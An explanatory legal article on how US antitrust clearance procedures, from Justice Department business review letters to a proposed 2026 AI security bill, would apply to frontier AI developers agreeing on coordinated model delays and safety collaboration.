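# Government Approval, Notice and Certification of Competitor Agreements, and Their Use for AI Safety

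## Why would AI developers need government clearance to agree on safety?

Government clearance of competitor agreements covers several legal procedures through which rival companies tell the state about a planned agreement and receive some protection from competition law, known in the US as antitrust law. The US Justice Department answers companies by letter, and the Commerce Department issues certificates for joint exporting. Ocean carriers file their agreements with a shipping regulator and wait for them to take effect. Australia's competition authority can approve an agreement that harms competition if the public benefits enough from it, and the European Commission ran a system of advance approval for about forty years before abandoning it. These procedures began to matter to the developers of the most capable AI models in 2026, because several of these companies' leaders said they wanted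 to slow down together.

An AI safety agreement is an agreement between competing AI developers meant to reduce a danger from AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists many possible forms, including joint safety testing, shared reports of incidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety work, and common technical standards. Some of this already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the evaluation.

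The hardest case for antitrust law is a coordinated delay, in which developers agree to hold back the training, testing or release of AI models for a time. Developers want a delay to be mutual because one that stops alone falls behind competitors that continue. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a pause by one company would only change which company led. A 2023 open letter asked every developer to stop large training runs for six months. None did (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*), and none could be confident that the others would follow.

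Suppose that four developers agree to delay any model that crosses a set cyber-capability threshold, meaning a certain level of skill at breaking into computer systems. For 60 days, each developer holds back only its own models over the threshold while a government body, such as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests them. The developers don't discuss prices, but the agreement still raises a legal problem because it is a promise among rivals about when they will sell.

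### The Sherman Act and limits on output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, courts read the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints. They also require an agreement, so a developer that decides alone to delay releasing a model for 60 days does not violate Section 1, even if it acts under heavy public pressure.

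It can be hard to tell a company's own decision from an agreement with a rival. In its charter, OpenAI pledges that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Stopping might count as a unilateral act, but assisting presumably needs the rival's consent, and OpenAI promises to settle the details case by case, so Felstead thinks the pledge could become an agreement to restrict output once OpenAI carried it out.

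Courts apply one of two tests to an agreement. Under the per se rule, they condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects or the reasons for them. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which requires a court to weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. In practice, the plaintiff first shows harm in some market. The defendants then offer a benefit to competition, the plaintiff may reply that a milder agreement would have achieved the same benefit, and the court balances the remaining harms and benefits. Defendants often win under the rule of reason, but they have almost nothing left to argue under the per se rule once the plaintiff has proved the agreement.

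An agreement to limit output usually falls under the per se rule, for the same reason as price-fixing. If the sellers of a product jointly make less of it, buyers compete for what there is and the price rises, even if the sellers never discussed price. A joint delay has a similar effect, because for 60 days the customers of all four developers must use older models and cannot switch to whichever of the four would have released first. With AI subscriptions, the harm would probably be lower quality at an unchanged price.

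Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn output limits between competitors as illegal per se. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because college football cannot exist unless teams agree on some things, and it still struck down the association's limits on televised games. Lawyers for the four developers would look for a similar argument, that the delay is part of a joint activity that benefits customers. It is not obvious what that activity would be, since each company can build and sell its models without the others.

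The antitrust risk depends largely on how firmly the developers commit. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models, and all of them resume once the model meets agreed safety conditions. Among the versions they describe, Felstead finds little antitrust risk in purely voluntary pausing and a serious risk of per se condemnation in a formal agreement. A version in which each developer contracts separately with a common auditor falls in between, because one company's failed test would still delay another's product.

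The 60-day agreement is milder in that respect, because a failed test delays only the model that failed. But it is still formal, and Felstead points out that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defection that would make developers keep to a delay are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

### Public safety as a defence

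The developers would naturally answer that the delay protects the public. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had an ethics rule against competitive bidding, which barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that bidding would lead engineers to do cheap and careless work, endangering public health and safety.

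The Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The rule of reason considers only an agreement's effect on competition, so the Court's reasoning did not depend on whether the society was right about engineers. Congress decided when it passed the Act that competition serves buyers in quality and safety as well as in price, so a defendant who claims that competition itself is dangerous is disputing the statute. The Court added that a company or profession with such a claim should take it to Congress, which can exempt particular industries.

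The Court's reasoning contains no exception for large dangers, and Felstead thinks judges are unlikely to accept that an industry is too dangerous for competition. He thinks a court might still treat a monitored delay, triggered by a test, more leniently than the engineers' ban, because the dangers of AI are larger and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. The 60-day delay also applies only to models that cross a threshold, whereas the engineers' ban covered every project, however simple.

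Officials who apply the Sherman Act as it stands face the same limit, so they can count a safety benefit only if it also benefits competition. If government testing made hospitals willing to buy models they would otherwise avoid, that might qualify, but preventing an attack on a hospital by repairing the model during the 60 days would not. To weigh safety for its own sake, officials therefore need a statute that authorizes it.

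Government involvement in an agreement does not by itself give companies immunity from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known about their buying programme and gone along with it. The Court held that this did not give them immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain it and the companies had not followed that procedure. By that reasoning, CAISI's participation would not make the agreement in the 60-day example lawful, even if it tested every model.

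### Who can sue

Four sorts of plaintiff can bring a case over the same agreement, and each decides independently of the others.

| Plaintiff | Legal basis | What the plaintiff can seek |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Sherman Act | Criminal penalties, including prison for individuals; court orders to stop |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Federal Trade Commission Act, which also reaches conduct that violates the Sherman Act | Orders to stop |
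| State attorneys general | Federal antitrust law, on behalf of their residents; their own states' antitrust laws | Treble damages; court orders to stop; penalties under state law |
| Private plaintiffs, such as customers | Clayton Act of 1914 | Treble damages; legal fees; court orders to stop |

Treble damages are three times the proven loss. If a delay cost ten million subscribers two dollars each, the loss would be $20 million and the award $60 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one defendant. Customers rarely sue individually over two dollars, so they bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

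This division matters more for clearance than any other feature of US antitrust law. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but it cannot stop California or a ChatGPT subscriber from suing. Only Congress can bind all four, and it has done so for only some kinds of agreement. Uncertainty about lawsuits can stop lawful agreements as well as unlawful ones. Felstead puts the practical question as one for a developer's general counsel, who must decide whether the company wants to spend years in litigation even if it would win.

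### The events of September 2026

The first open attempt at a coordinated delay drew a private lawsuit within a week. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged developers across the industry to slow the improvement of their models together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed it the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the developers' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according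 to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

On 18 September, in *Buist v. Anthropic*, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. In a single claim under Section 1, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow the rate at which their competing products improve. They seek treble damages and an injunction. The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which private agreement replaces both independent decisions to slow down and requests to the government for regulation or an exemption. They do not object to companies doing either of those things.

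The lawsuit relies on executives' public statements and press reports, which is unusual for a conspiracy case. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings in the filing. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They add that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as a sign of intent. A developer that asks for clearance, fails to get it and proceeds anyway may therefore have given plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

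Both the agreement and the loss are hard to prove. Endorsing an essay on social media falls short of committing to delay a particular model, and without an agreement there is no violation. As for the loss, the plaintiffs allege a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that subscribers pay the same monthly price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the plaintiffs concede that the effect has not reached the products, but argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives about what to invest in and release.

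As of 3 October 2026, the court had not ruled on any of this or certified a class. The plaintiffs had served all four companies, whose responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The first case conference was set for 23 December.

### Six features on which clearance procedures differ

A clearance procedure can give full, partial or no protection against a suit like *Buist*. How useful it would be to the four developers in the 60-day example depends on six features.

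- Who must act. Some procedures give no protection until an official decides. In a notice regime the companies act, by informing the government, and protection follows without anyone's approval.
- What official silence means. When a deadline passes without a word from the agency, the agreement may take effect, or the companies may be no better off than on the day they applied. An agency with few staff will be silent often, so the choice can settle most cases.
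- The legal test. A reviewer may have to look at competition alone, or a statute may allow the reviewer to set public benefits against the harm. After *Professional Engineers*, this determines whether anyone can count the cyberattacks that a delay prevents.
- Whom the result binds. A favourable answer may commit only the agency that gave it, or it may also stop state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. Some laws take a middle course and leave private suits possible while reducing the damages. No US procedure binds a foreign competition authority.
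- How long it takes. A developer may learn that a model has crossed the threshold only when the model is nearly ready to sell, and a review of three months would then outlast the 60-day delay. The four developers would have to submit the agreement beforehand, and the reviewer would have to judge a threshold without knowing which models it will catch.
- What the agency publishes. Customers and smaller rivals cannot object to an agreement that they have never seen. Full publication, on the other hand, could show attackers what the tests look for, and news that a particular model is on hold would tell competitors how far its developer has got.

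## How much protection does a letter from the Justice Department or the FTC give?

Companies can ask either of the two federal antitrust agencies for its view of an agreement before they carry it out. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division replies with a business review letter, which states whether the Division currently intends to challenge the proposed conduct. The FTC replies with an advisory opinion. AI developers could request either without any new law. A favourable reply makes a suit by the agency that sent it unlikely, but it does not limit suits by state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

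### The business review letter

The business review procedure grew out of an older practice, the "railroad release", in which the Antitrust Division agreed not to start criminal proceedings over a plan. The procedure's rules are in 28 CFR 50.6, the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010), whose wording dates from 1977.

In the 60-day example, the four developers would send their request to the head of the Division before the agreement took effect, because the Division considers only proposed conduct. All four would have to join the request, since a letter does not cover a company that did not join. They would have to give the Division "full and true disclosure", meaning all relevant data, complete copies of the agreement and a detailed account of any oral understandings. The Division can ask for more information, investigate on its own, or refuse to consider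 the request.

Many requests concern joint ventures or information exchanges. For these, the Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* lists what companies can send at the start to speed up the review. For an information exchange, the list includes a sample of everything the companies will share, the names of competitors outside the group, the ten largest customers in their market, details of any safeguards that keep one firm's data from its rivals, and documents that discuss whether the exchange is legal or how it might affect prices. For companies that send this material, the Antitrust Division tries to answer within 60 to 90 days, but it calls these periods "targets, not deadlines".

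The Division can then state its present enforcement intention, decline to take a position, or do whatever else it considers appropriate. Companies can rely only on a signed letter, not on what an official tells them by phone. If the Division doesn't reply, the rules still let it act later, however long it has held the documents. Companies may withdraw a request at any time, but the Division may keep what they sent and use it "for all governmental purposes".

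When the Division answers a request, it makes the request and its reply public, and it releases the supporting material within 30 days. A company can ask for a delay if it identifies the documents, says how long they must stay private and shows good cause, such as harm to its dealings with customers. The rules also make exceptions for statutory limits on disclosure and for "the national interest". Developers would probably rely on the national-interest exception to keep the details of a cyber-capability test from attackers.

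Publication helps private plaintiffs, a drawback that matters more after *Buist*. The plaintiffs in that case had only public statements and press reports. If the four companies had applied for a letter on a coordinated delay, the next plaintiffs could read the agreement in the Division's public file. They would no longer have to prove that the agreement existed, though they would still have to prove that it was unreasonable and cost them money.

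A favourable letter describes the Division's intention on the date of the letter. The Division "remains completely free" to bring any case that it later believes the public interest requires. According to the rules, it had never brought a criminal case against companies that disclosed everything when they applied. That gives executives some comfort, but it does not commit the Division to the same practice in future.

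### FTC advisory opinions

The FTC issues two kinds of advisory opinion, which give very different protection. Under sections 1.1 to 1.4 of *16 CFR Part 1*, the commissioners may answer a request that raises a substantial or novel question without clear precedent, or one of significant public interest, and the agency's staff may answer the rest. An applicant names the companies involved, states the question and the legal provision behind it, and gives all the facts it thinks material. The FTC publishes the request and the advice as soon as the applicant has received the answer, but applicants can ask it to keep particular information confidential.

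If the commissioners give the advice, the FTC will not proceed against the applicant for anything done in good-faith reliance on it. The applicant must have presented all the relevant facts accurately, and must stop promptly if the commissioners revoke the opinion. This is a firmer commitment than the Justice Department makes, because it protects what a company did before the opinion was revoked. The FTC makes no such promise when its staff give the advice, and the Commission may rescind that advice and start a case.

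| Favourable answer | Can the Justice Department sue? | Can the FTC sue? | Can states and private plaintiffs sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Yes, if it changes its position | Yes | Yes |
| Opinion from the commissioners | Yes | Not over good-faith reliance before revocation | Yes |
| Opinion from FTC staff | Yes | Yes, if the Commission rescinds the advice | Yes |

A coordinated delay among the leading AI developers seems novel and important enough for the Federal Trade Commission's commissioners to issue an opinion on it themselves, but they rarely do so. The FTC's *Guidance From Staff of the Bureau of Competition's Health Care Division* reports more than 100 opinions on health care since 1982, of which the commissioners issued nine. Staff write most opinions, even when the applicant asks for the commissioners' view. Some opinions take weeks, but they typically take at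 least several months.

The FTC also discourages requests that it could answer only after extensive investigation or testing. Its staff do not routinely verify what applicants tell them, and they cannot compel outsiders to help. They would therefore be badly placed to judge whether a cyber-capability threshold is sensible or whether CAISI needs 60 days. But under the guidance, staff may be able to advise whether an agreement is illegal per se even when its market effects are too uncertain to assess. That advice would be valuable for a coordinated delay, because much of the legal risk depends on which test a court applies.

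The FTC refuses requests about conduct that has already begun, and may open an investigation instead. OpenAI has said that its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind is already under way, so the companies would have to propose something new, explain how it differs from what they already do, and draft its terms without yet agreeing to them. The FTC also generally refuses to let a request be withdrawn if the applicant's only reason is that it expects an unfavourable opinion, whereas the Justice Department allows withdrawal at any time.

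### The record, and the restart in 2026

Few companies use the Justice Department's procedure. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* counts more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, or about five a year. Companies submitted fewer than five requests each year from 2009 to 2019. The department issued nine letters in 2020, when it offered seven-day reviews for pandemic projects. Apart from those reviews, it generally answered within three to six months.

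The programme was inactive from the start of the Biden administration in 2021. On 8 July 2026 Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general, announced its return and gave companies an "open invitation" to apply. Morrison Foerster warns that answers may now take longer than six months because the Division is short of staff.

By early December 2026 there was no public report that an AI developer had applied. A request could still be pending, since the Division publishes requests only when it answers them. The companies have openly sought a broad exemption, which Trump administration officials dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360.

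It is hard to tell how officials would receive a request. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a senior US official saying that enforcers need to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem, and an application would give them more information. But FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

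### CyberPoint and IEEE

The closest precedent for an AI safety agreement is the Division's October 2014 letter to CyberPoint International, a cybersecurity company. CyberPoint planned a platform called TruSTAR, on which member companies would share reports of cyberattacks and ways to stop them. The Division wrote that it had no present intention to challenge the plan. The reports would be technical, and CyberPoint had assured the Division that members would not exchange competitively sensitive information such as prices, costs or output.

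AI developers could ask the Division to review a similar platform for reports of dangerous model behaviour or new ways to get around a model's safeguards. The Division reviewed TruSTAR's rules and did not need to look at each report, so a single letter covered exchanges that nobody could have foreseen. That partly answers the complaint that a months-long review is useless in a fast-moving field. The letter offers much less support for a coordinated delay, because attack reports contain no information about when a product will go on sale, whereas the purpose of the 60-day agreement is to settle how long certain products stay off the market.

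A second case shows how a letter can lose its value while remaining in force. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) sets technical standards, including those behind Wi-Fi. Companies that own patents essential to a standard often promise to license them on reasonable terms. IEEE proposed a policy that defined "reasonable" and limited when a patent owner who had made this promise could ask a court to block an unlicensed product. Patent owners feared lower royalties, while many manufacturers welcomed the change. In February 2015 the Division, under Acting Assistant Attorney General Renata Hesse, wrote that it had no present intention to challenge the policy.

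In September 2020 Makan Delrahim, who led the Division under the first Trump administration, sent IEEE a supplement to the 2015 letter. He wrote that people had wrongly cited the letter as an endorsement of the policy, and that parts of its analysis were out of date. The Division did not sue. But IEEE's members could no longer point to the 2015 letter as the government's settled view, and opponents of the policy had a newer letter to quote.

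Delrahim was right that a statement of enforcement intentions is not an endorsement. The episode should still concern AI developers, because their agreement would probably outlast the tenure of the officials who reviewed it. A developer that has planned its releases around a standing agreement to delay dangerous models cannot easily redo those plans each time the Division's leadership changes.

### The missing guidelines

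Until December 2024, companies could also use written guidance without applying to anyone. The two agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) explained how officials analysed joint projects and set out "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. According to Felstead, the agencies said they withdrew the guidelines because these relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner but not yet its chairman, dissented. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, objects that the agencies offered no replacement.

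On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). In its comment, the Competitive Enterprise Institute asked specifically for guidance on AI safety and security. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants the agencies to restore the old safe harbour for collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%, and to add another for joint research with a limit of 25%. Neither safe harbour would help the four developers in the example much, because their combined share is almost certainly higher. The old safe harbour also excluded agreements that are illegal per se.

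Felstead more usefully suggests that new guidelines explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. The agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security collaboration when Just Security published *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, some time after 23 July 2026. Antitrust specialists were still asking for it in November.

### Prompt letters or an exemption?

Just Security argues that letters and guidance cannot solve the developers' problem. Letters often take months, and researchers who discover a shared weakness may need to call their counterparts at another company the same day. In-house lawyers will not let them make that call while the law is unclear. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He testified that, because of antitrust concerns, members had "not had a conversation about how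 to counter" efforts to copy US models by training on their outputs.

The article also objects that no statement from a federal agency stops private or state suits, and it uses the history of cybersecurity to show why this matters. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC jointly declared that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cyber-threat information. CyberPoint received its letter six months later. Enough uncertainty remained that Congress passed a statutory exemption for such sharing in December 2015. Although the contributors have a stake in the argument, having worked on a legislative proposal for AI, the sequence of events supports it.

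For *AI & Antitrust*, published on 17 November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked its panel of experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Two of the experts quoted specifically recommended business review letters. One asked for "prompt (!) responses" and worried about industries that have used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The other expected Congress to write a poor exemption, but wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

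There is also a political argument for letters, since the companies may never get their exemption. According to Huamani, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

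Prompt letters would probably be enough for much of that work. If developers share technical reports under rules like CyberPoint's, a customer would struggle to show any loss, so the suits that a letter doesn't prevent are unlikely to succeed. Customers could more easily show a loss from a coordinated delay, because they would wait longer for better models. Another of the Chamber's experts, who also prefers guidance to an exemption, doubts that agencies may weigh safety against competition after *Professional Engineers*. Even if the Division answered a request about the 60-day agreement favourably within a week, a subscriber could still sue.

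## What does a notice achieve when nobody has to approve it?

Congress can protect companies from state and private antitrust suits as well as federal ones. Since 1984 it has given joint research some of that protection, part of which companies get by sending the government a notice that no official has to approve. In July 2026 a group of senators and representatives proposed a similar notice that would fully exempt coordinated delays between AI developers from antitrust law.

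### The research venture act

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 in response to complaints that the threat of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. In 1993 it extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. In 2004 it extended the act again, to bodies that set technical standards.

Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason even if it has filed nothing, in suits under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws. A business review letter cannot guarantee this treatment because it does not bind courts.

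Filing a notice adds a limit on damages. The venture tells the Justice Department and the FTC who its members are and what it is for, and the government publishes a short summary in the Federal Register, its daily journal. Plaintiffs who win can then recover only their actual loss. In the earlier example of ten million subscribers, they would recover $20 million instead of $60 million. A venture that defeats a suit may also recover its legal fees. Publishing the summary does not approve the venture, and either agency can still sue.

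The protection is modest enough that Congress could offer it without a review. A harmful venture still loses in court, and its customers still recover their losses.

Much AI safety research would probably qualify. The act covers experiments, testing models and prototypes, and exchanging research information, so Felstead expects it to protect developers that jointly design tests for dangerous behaviour or share benchmarks. But the act guarantees the rule of reason only to companies "making or performing a contract" for a joint venture. A researcher who calls a counterpart at another company about a new weakness has no contract. Just Security concludes that the notice will generally be unavailable for such work, because the work is poorly suited to formal contracts.

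The act also excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets, distributes or provides a product, as the 60-day agreement does. The four developers could file a notice for joint work on the cyber-capability test, but their promise to hold back models would remain under ordinary antitrust law. Felstead suggests amending the act to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, if the companies agree on them through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process".

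### The cybersecurity exemption of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further than the research act by exempting an activity from antitrust law altogether. Private companies may exchange signs of a cyber threat and measures against it, and help one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack. They do not have to sign a contract or file a notice.

The exemption was a small change in competition policy, and its value was the legal certainty it gave. The Justice Department and FTC had already indicated in a 2014 statement that they did not want to stop the conduct it protected. Just Security, which favours a similar law for AI, concedes that the act may have done little to change what was legal.

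Congress wrote the 2015 act to expire after ten years, and SC Media has published a call to renew it. The AI bill that builds on the act has no expiry date.

### The AI security bill

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) on 23 July 2026. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, introduced a House companion bill of the same name (H.R. 9914) that day, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee.

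The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of somebody else's. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

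The text covers much more than distillation. It lists six risks:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system
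- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or serves one of the four countries

Section 3 then exempts two kinds of cooperation, on different terms.

| | Sharing information or assistance | Coordinated delay or other limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Written notice to the head of the Antitrust Division before the delay starts |
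| Waiting period or approval | None | None |
| What the companies must prove if sued | Good faith and exclusive purpose | Good faith and exclusive purpose |
| Ban on price-fixing, boycotts and similar conduct | Applies | Does not apply |
| What the public learns | Nothing, since no notice exists | Nothing, since the notice is secret |

"Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its engineers or computers to deal with a covered risk. A company that receives information or assistance must have reasonable internal controls that limit the use of either for other purposes.

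The bill uses the 2015 act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state antitrust law and the FTC's statute. A developer that qualified for the exemption would therefore have a defence against all four kinds of plaintiff.

Senator Adam Schiff's office says the bill tracks the 2015 act (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). That is fair for information sharing, but the 2015 act has nothing like the bill's clause on delays. In 2015 Congress confirmed the legality of conduct that was probably already lawful. The delay clause would go further and legalise agreements that courts might now condemn under the per se rule, so the good record of the 2015 cybersecurity exemption is weak evidence that the clause would be safe.

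The clause could also cover much more than a 60-day test. It applies to limits on training and development as well as release, and self-improving AI is among the listed risks. An open-ended agreement to slow all frontier AI development, like the one the plaintiffs in *Buist* allege, might qualify if the companies filed a notice first and could prove their purpose. The clause would not protect an agreement that companies had already carried out without notice.

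### The 60-day delay under the bill

The four developers could easily identify a covered risk, since the list includes AI that substantially helps anyone develop or use an offensive cyber weapon. They would write to the head of the Antitrust Division describing that risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to attach the agreement, justify the threshold or estimate the cost to customers. They could begin the delay the same day they sent the notice. The Division would not have to reply, and a failure to reply would have no effect.

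It is less clear how often the companies would have to give notice. The bill requires it before they undertake "the proposed coordinated delay or limitation". A court could read that as the standing agreement or as each occasion when a model crosses the threshold. Cautious lawyers would file for the agreement and again on each occasion.

A filed notice would not stop a subscriber from suing. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the defendants must raise and prove it. Each developer would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk. Judges can seldom settle questions of motive before the parties exchange documents, so the developers might spend a year or more handing over internal emails. To use the defence, they would also have to show that they had given notice, which would probably bring the secret filing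 into the case.

Although the bill says "exclusive," it allows other purposes to account for an insubstantial part of the action. A plaintiff could still argue that developers want a mutual delay partly to protect their market share, and that this is a second, substantial purpose. The developers would answer that nobody would delay without a mutual promise, so the agreement has to be mutual to reduce the risk. The developers' answer seems better, but the bill's text does not settle the point.

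One developer could also lose its defence while the others kept theirs. Suppose that three have clean records and the fourth has an email from a sales director, pleased that the delay will give an older model two more months without competition. The fourth might lose its defence over that email. It would then face treble damages, because the bill does not reduce the award for companies that filed a notice but failed to prove their purpose.

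In that respect the old research act is safer for a developer. It gives only partial protection, but that protection depends mainly on what a venture does and whether it filed a notice, which a general counsel can check in advance. The bill would excuse a developer completely or not at all, depending on how a court later judged its motives.

### Forbidden conduct and the delay clause

The sponsors' summaries of the bill differ from its text on what stays illegal. Schiff's office lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation. Senator Jim Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), says the bill explicitly prohibits them. But section 3(d) applies the list only to "Subsection (a)(1)", which covers sharing information and assistance, and not to subsection (a)(2), which covers delays.

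The drafters may have had a good reason for the omission, because a joint refusal to release a model resembles a boycott of the customers who want it. A ban on boycotts could therefore cancel the exemption for the agreements the clause is meant to allow. The omission also doesn't make ordinary price-fixing legal. The clause covers only agreements that reduce a listed risk by delaying or limiting AI, and companies would struggle to prove that a common subscription price had no other purpose.

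Cases are harder when the forbidden conduct is itself a way of limiting AI. Developers might allocate markets by dividing vetted industries among themselves and each offering a dangerous model only to its own. They might fix prices by setting a high minimum for a cyber tool to keep casual users away. They might exchange price or cost information by telling each other, while negotiating a delay, how much revenue they expect to lose. The companies could at least argue that the delay clause covers each of these.

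Smaller rivals are most at risk, because the clause covers limits on "artificial intelligence" in general, not just on the companies' own models. Google sells cloud computing as well as AI models. If it agreed with other large developers and cloud companies not to host any model that had failed their chosen test, a start-up could lose access to customers under an agreement it had not joined. The start-up would not see the notice. It could sue, but the companies would have a defence if they proved safety was their only substantial purpose.

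Congress could deal with most of this in a short amendment that applies the list to both clauses, states that a notified delay is not in itself a boycott, and limits the delay clause to the parties' own models.

The list is also shorter than the one in the 2015 act, which adds exchanges of customer lists and of information about future competitive planning. Release dates are part of such planning, so leaving it off the list makes sense for a bill that allows delays. But the omission also applies to information sharing, and the Division would receive no notice that rivals were discussing their plans.

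### An injunction for increasing risk

The Attorney General could sue to stop an agreement that violates antitrust law. The companies would lose their protection from such an injunction if they failed to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their conduct was "reasonably likely to result in an overall increase" in the covered risks, even if they meant well. If the government stopped the delay, companies whose purpose was genuine would still owe no damages for the time already past.

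A delay made in good faith could still increase risk. The held-back model might be the best tool for finding and repairing weaknesses in hospital software. A less careful developer outside the agreement might take the lead, or a Chinese lab might catch up. The Attorney General would have to weigh these dangers against the attacks that the delay prevents. That requires a forecast about technology and foreign competitors, which antitrust lawyers have no special skill at making.

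Yet the bill names no technical agency. Schiff's office mentions agreements made through CAISI, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center or the Frontier Model Forum, but the bill's text includes none of them. It does not oblige the Attorney General to consult CAISI, or CAISI to help. The bill also limits use of the notice to the injunction provisions. The Division could presumably show the notice to CAISI while preparing a case, but would have a weaker legal basis for routinely passing it on so that CAISI could track which models were on hold.

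Timing would further limit this power. If the Division learned of a 60-day delay on the day it began, it would have 60 days to gather the facts, find experts, choose a position and persuade a judge before the delay ended anyway. An injunction is a more realistic threat to a standing agreement or a long slowdown.

### Speed against prior checks

Supporters of the bill mainly cite its speed, and Just Security finds letters inadequate because they are too slow. In a statement that Schiff's office published, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI added that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division in 2025, also endorsed the bill. She accepted that information sharing between rivals can harm competition, but judged that the exemption was well drafted to minimise that danger.

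The endorsements the sponsors published focus on sharing threat information and coordinating defences, and none discusses joint delays. The summary from Banks's office leaves the delay clause out of its list of key provisions.

Just Security argues for that clause. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model, which had strong cyber capabilities, to a limited set of trusted partners, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A limited release also slows distillation, but only if every company with a comparable model takes part, because a copier needs access to only one of those models. The article also cites an executive order that calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before release. Under the bill, developers could agree to give the government longer, as in the 60-day example.

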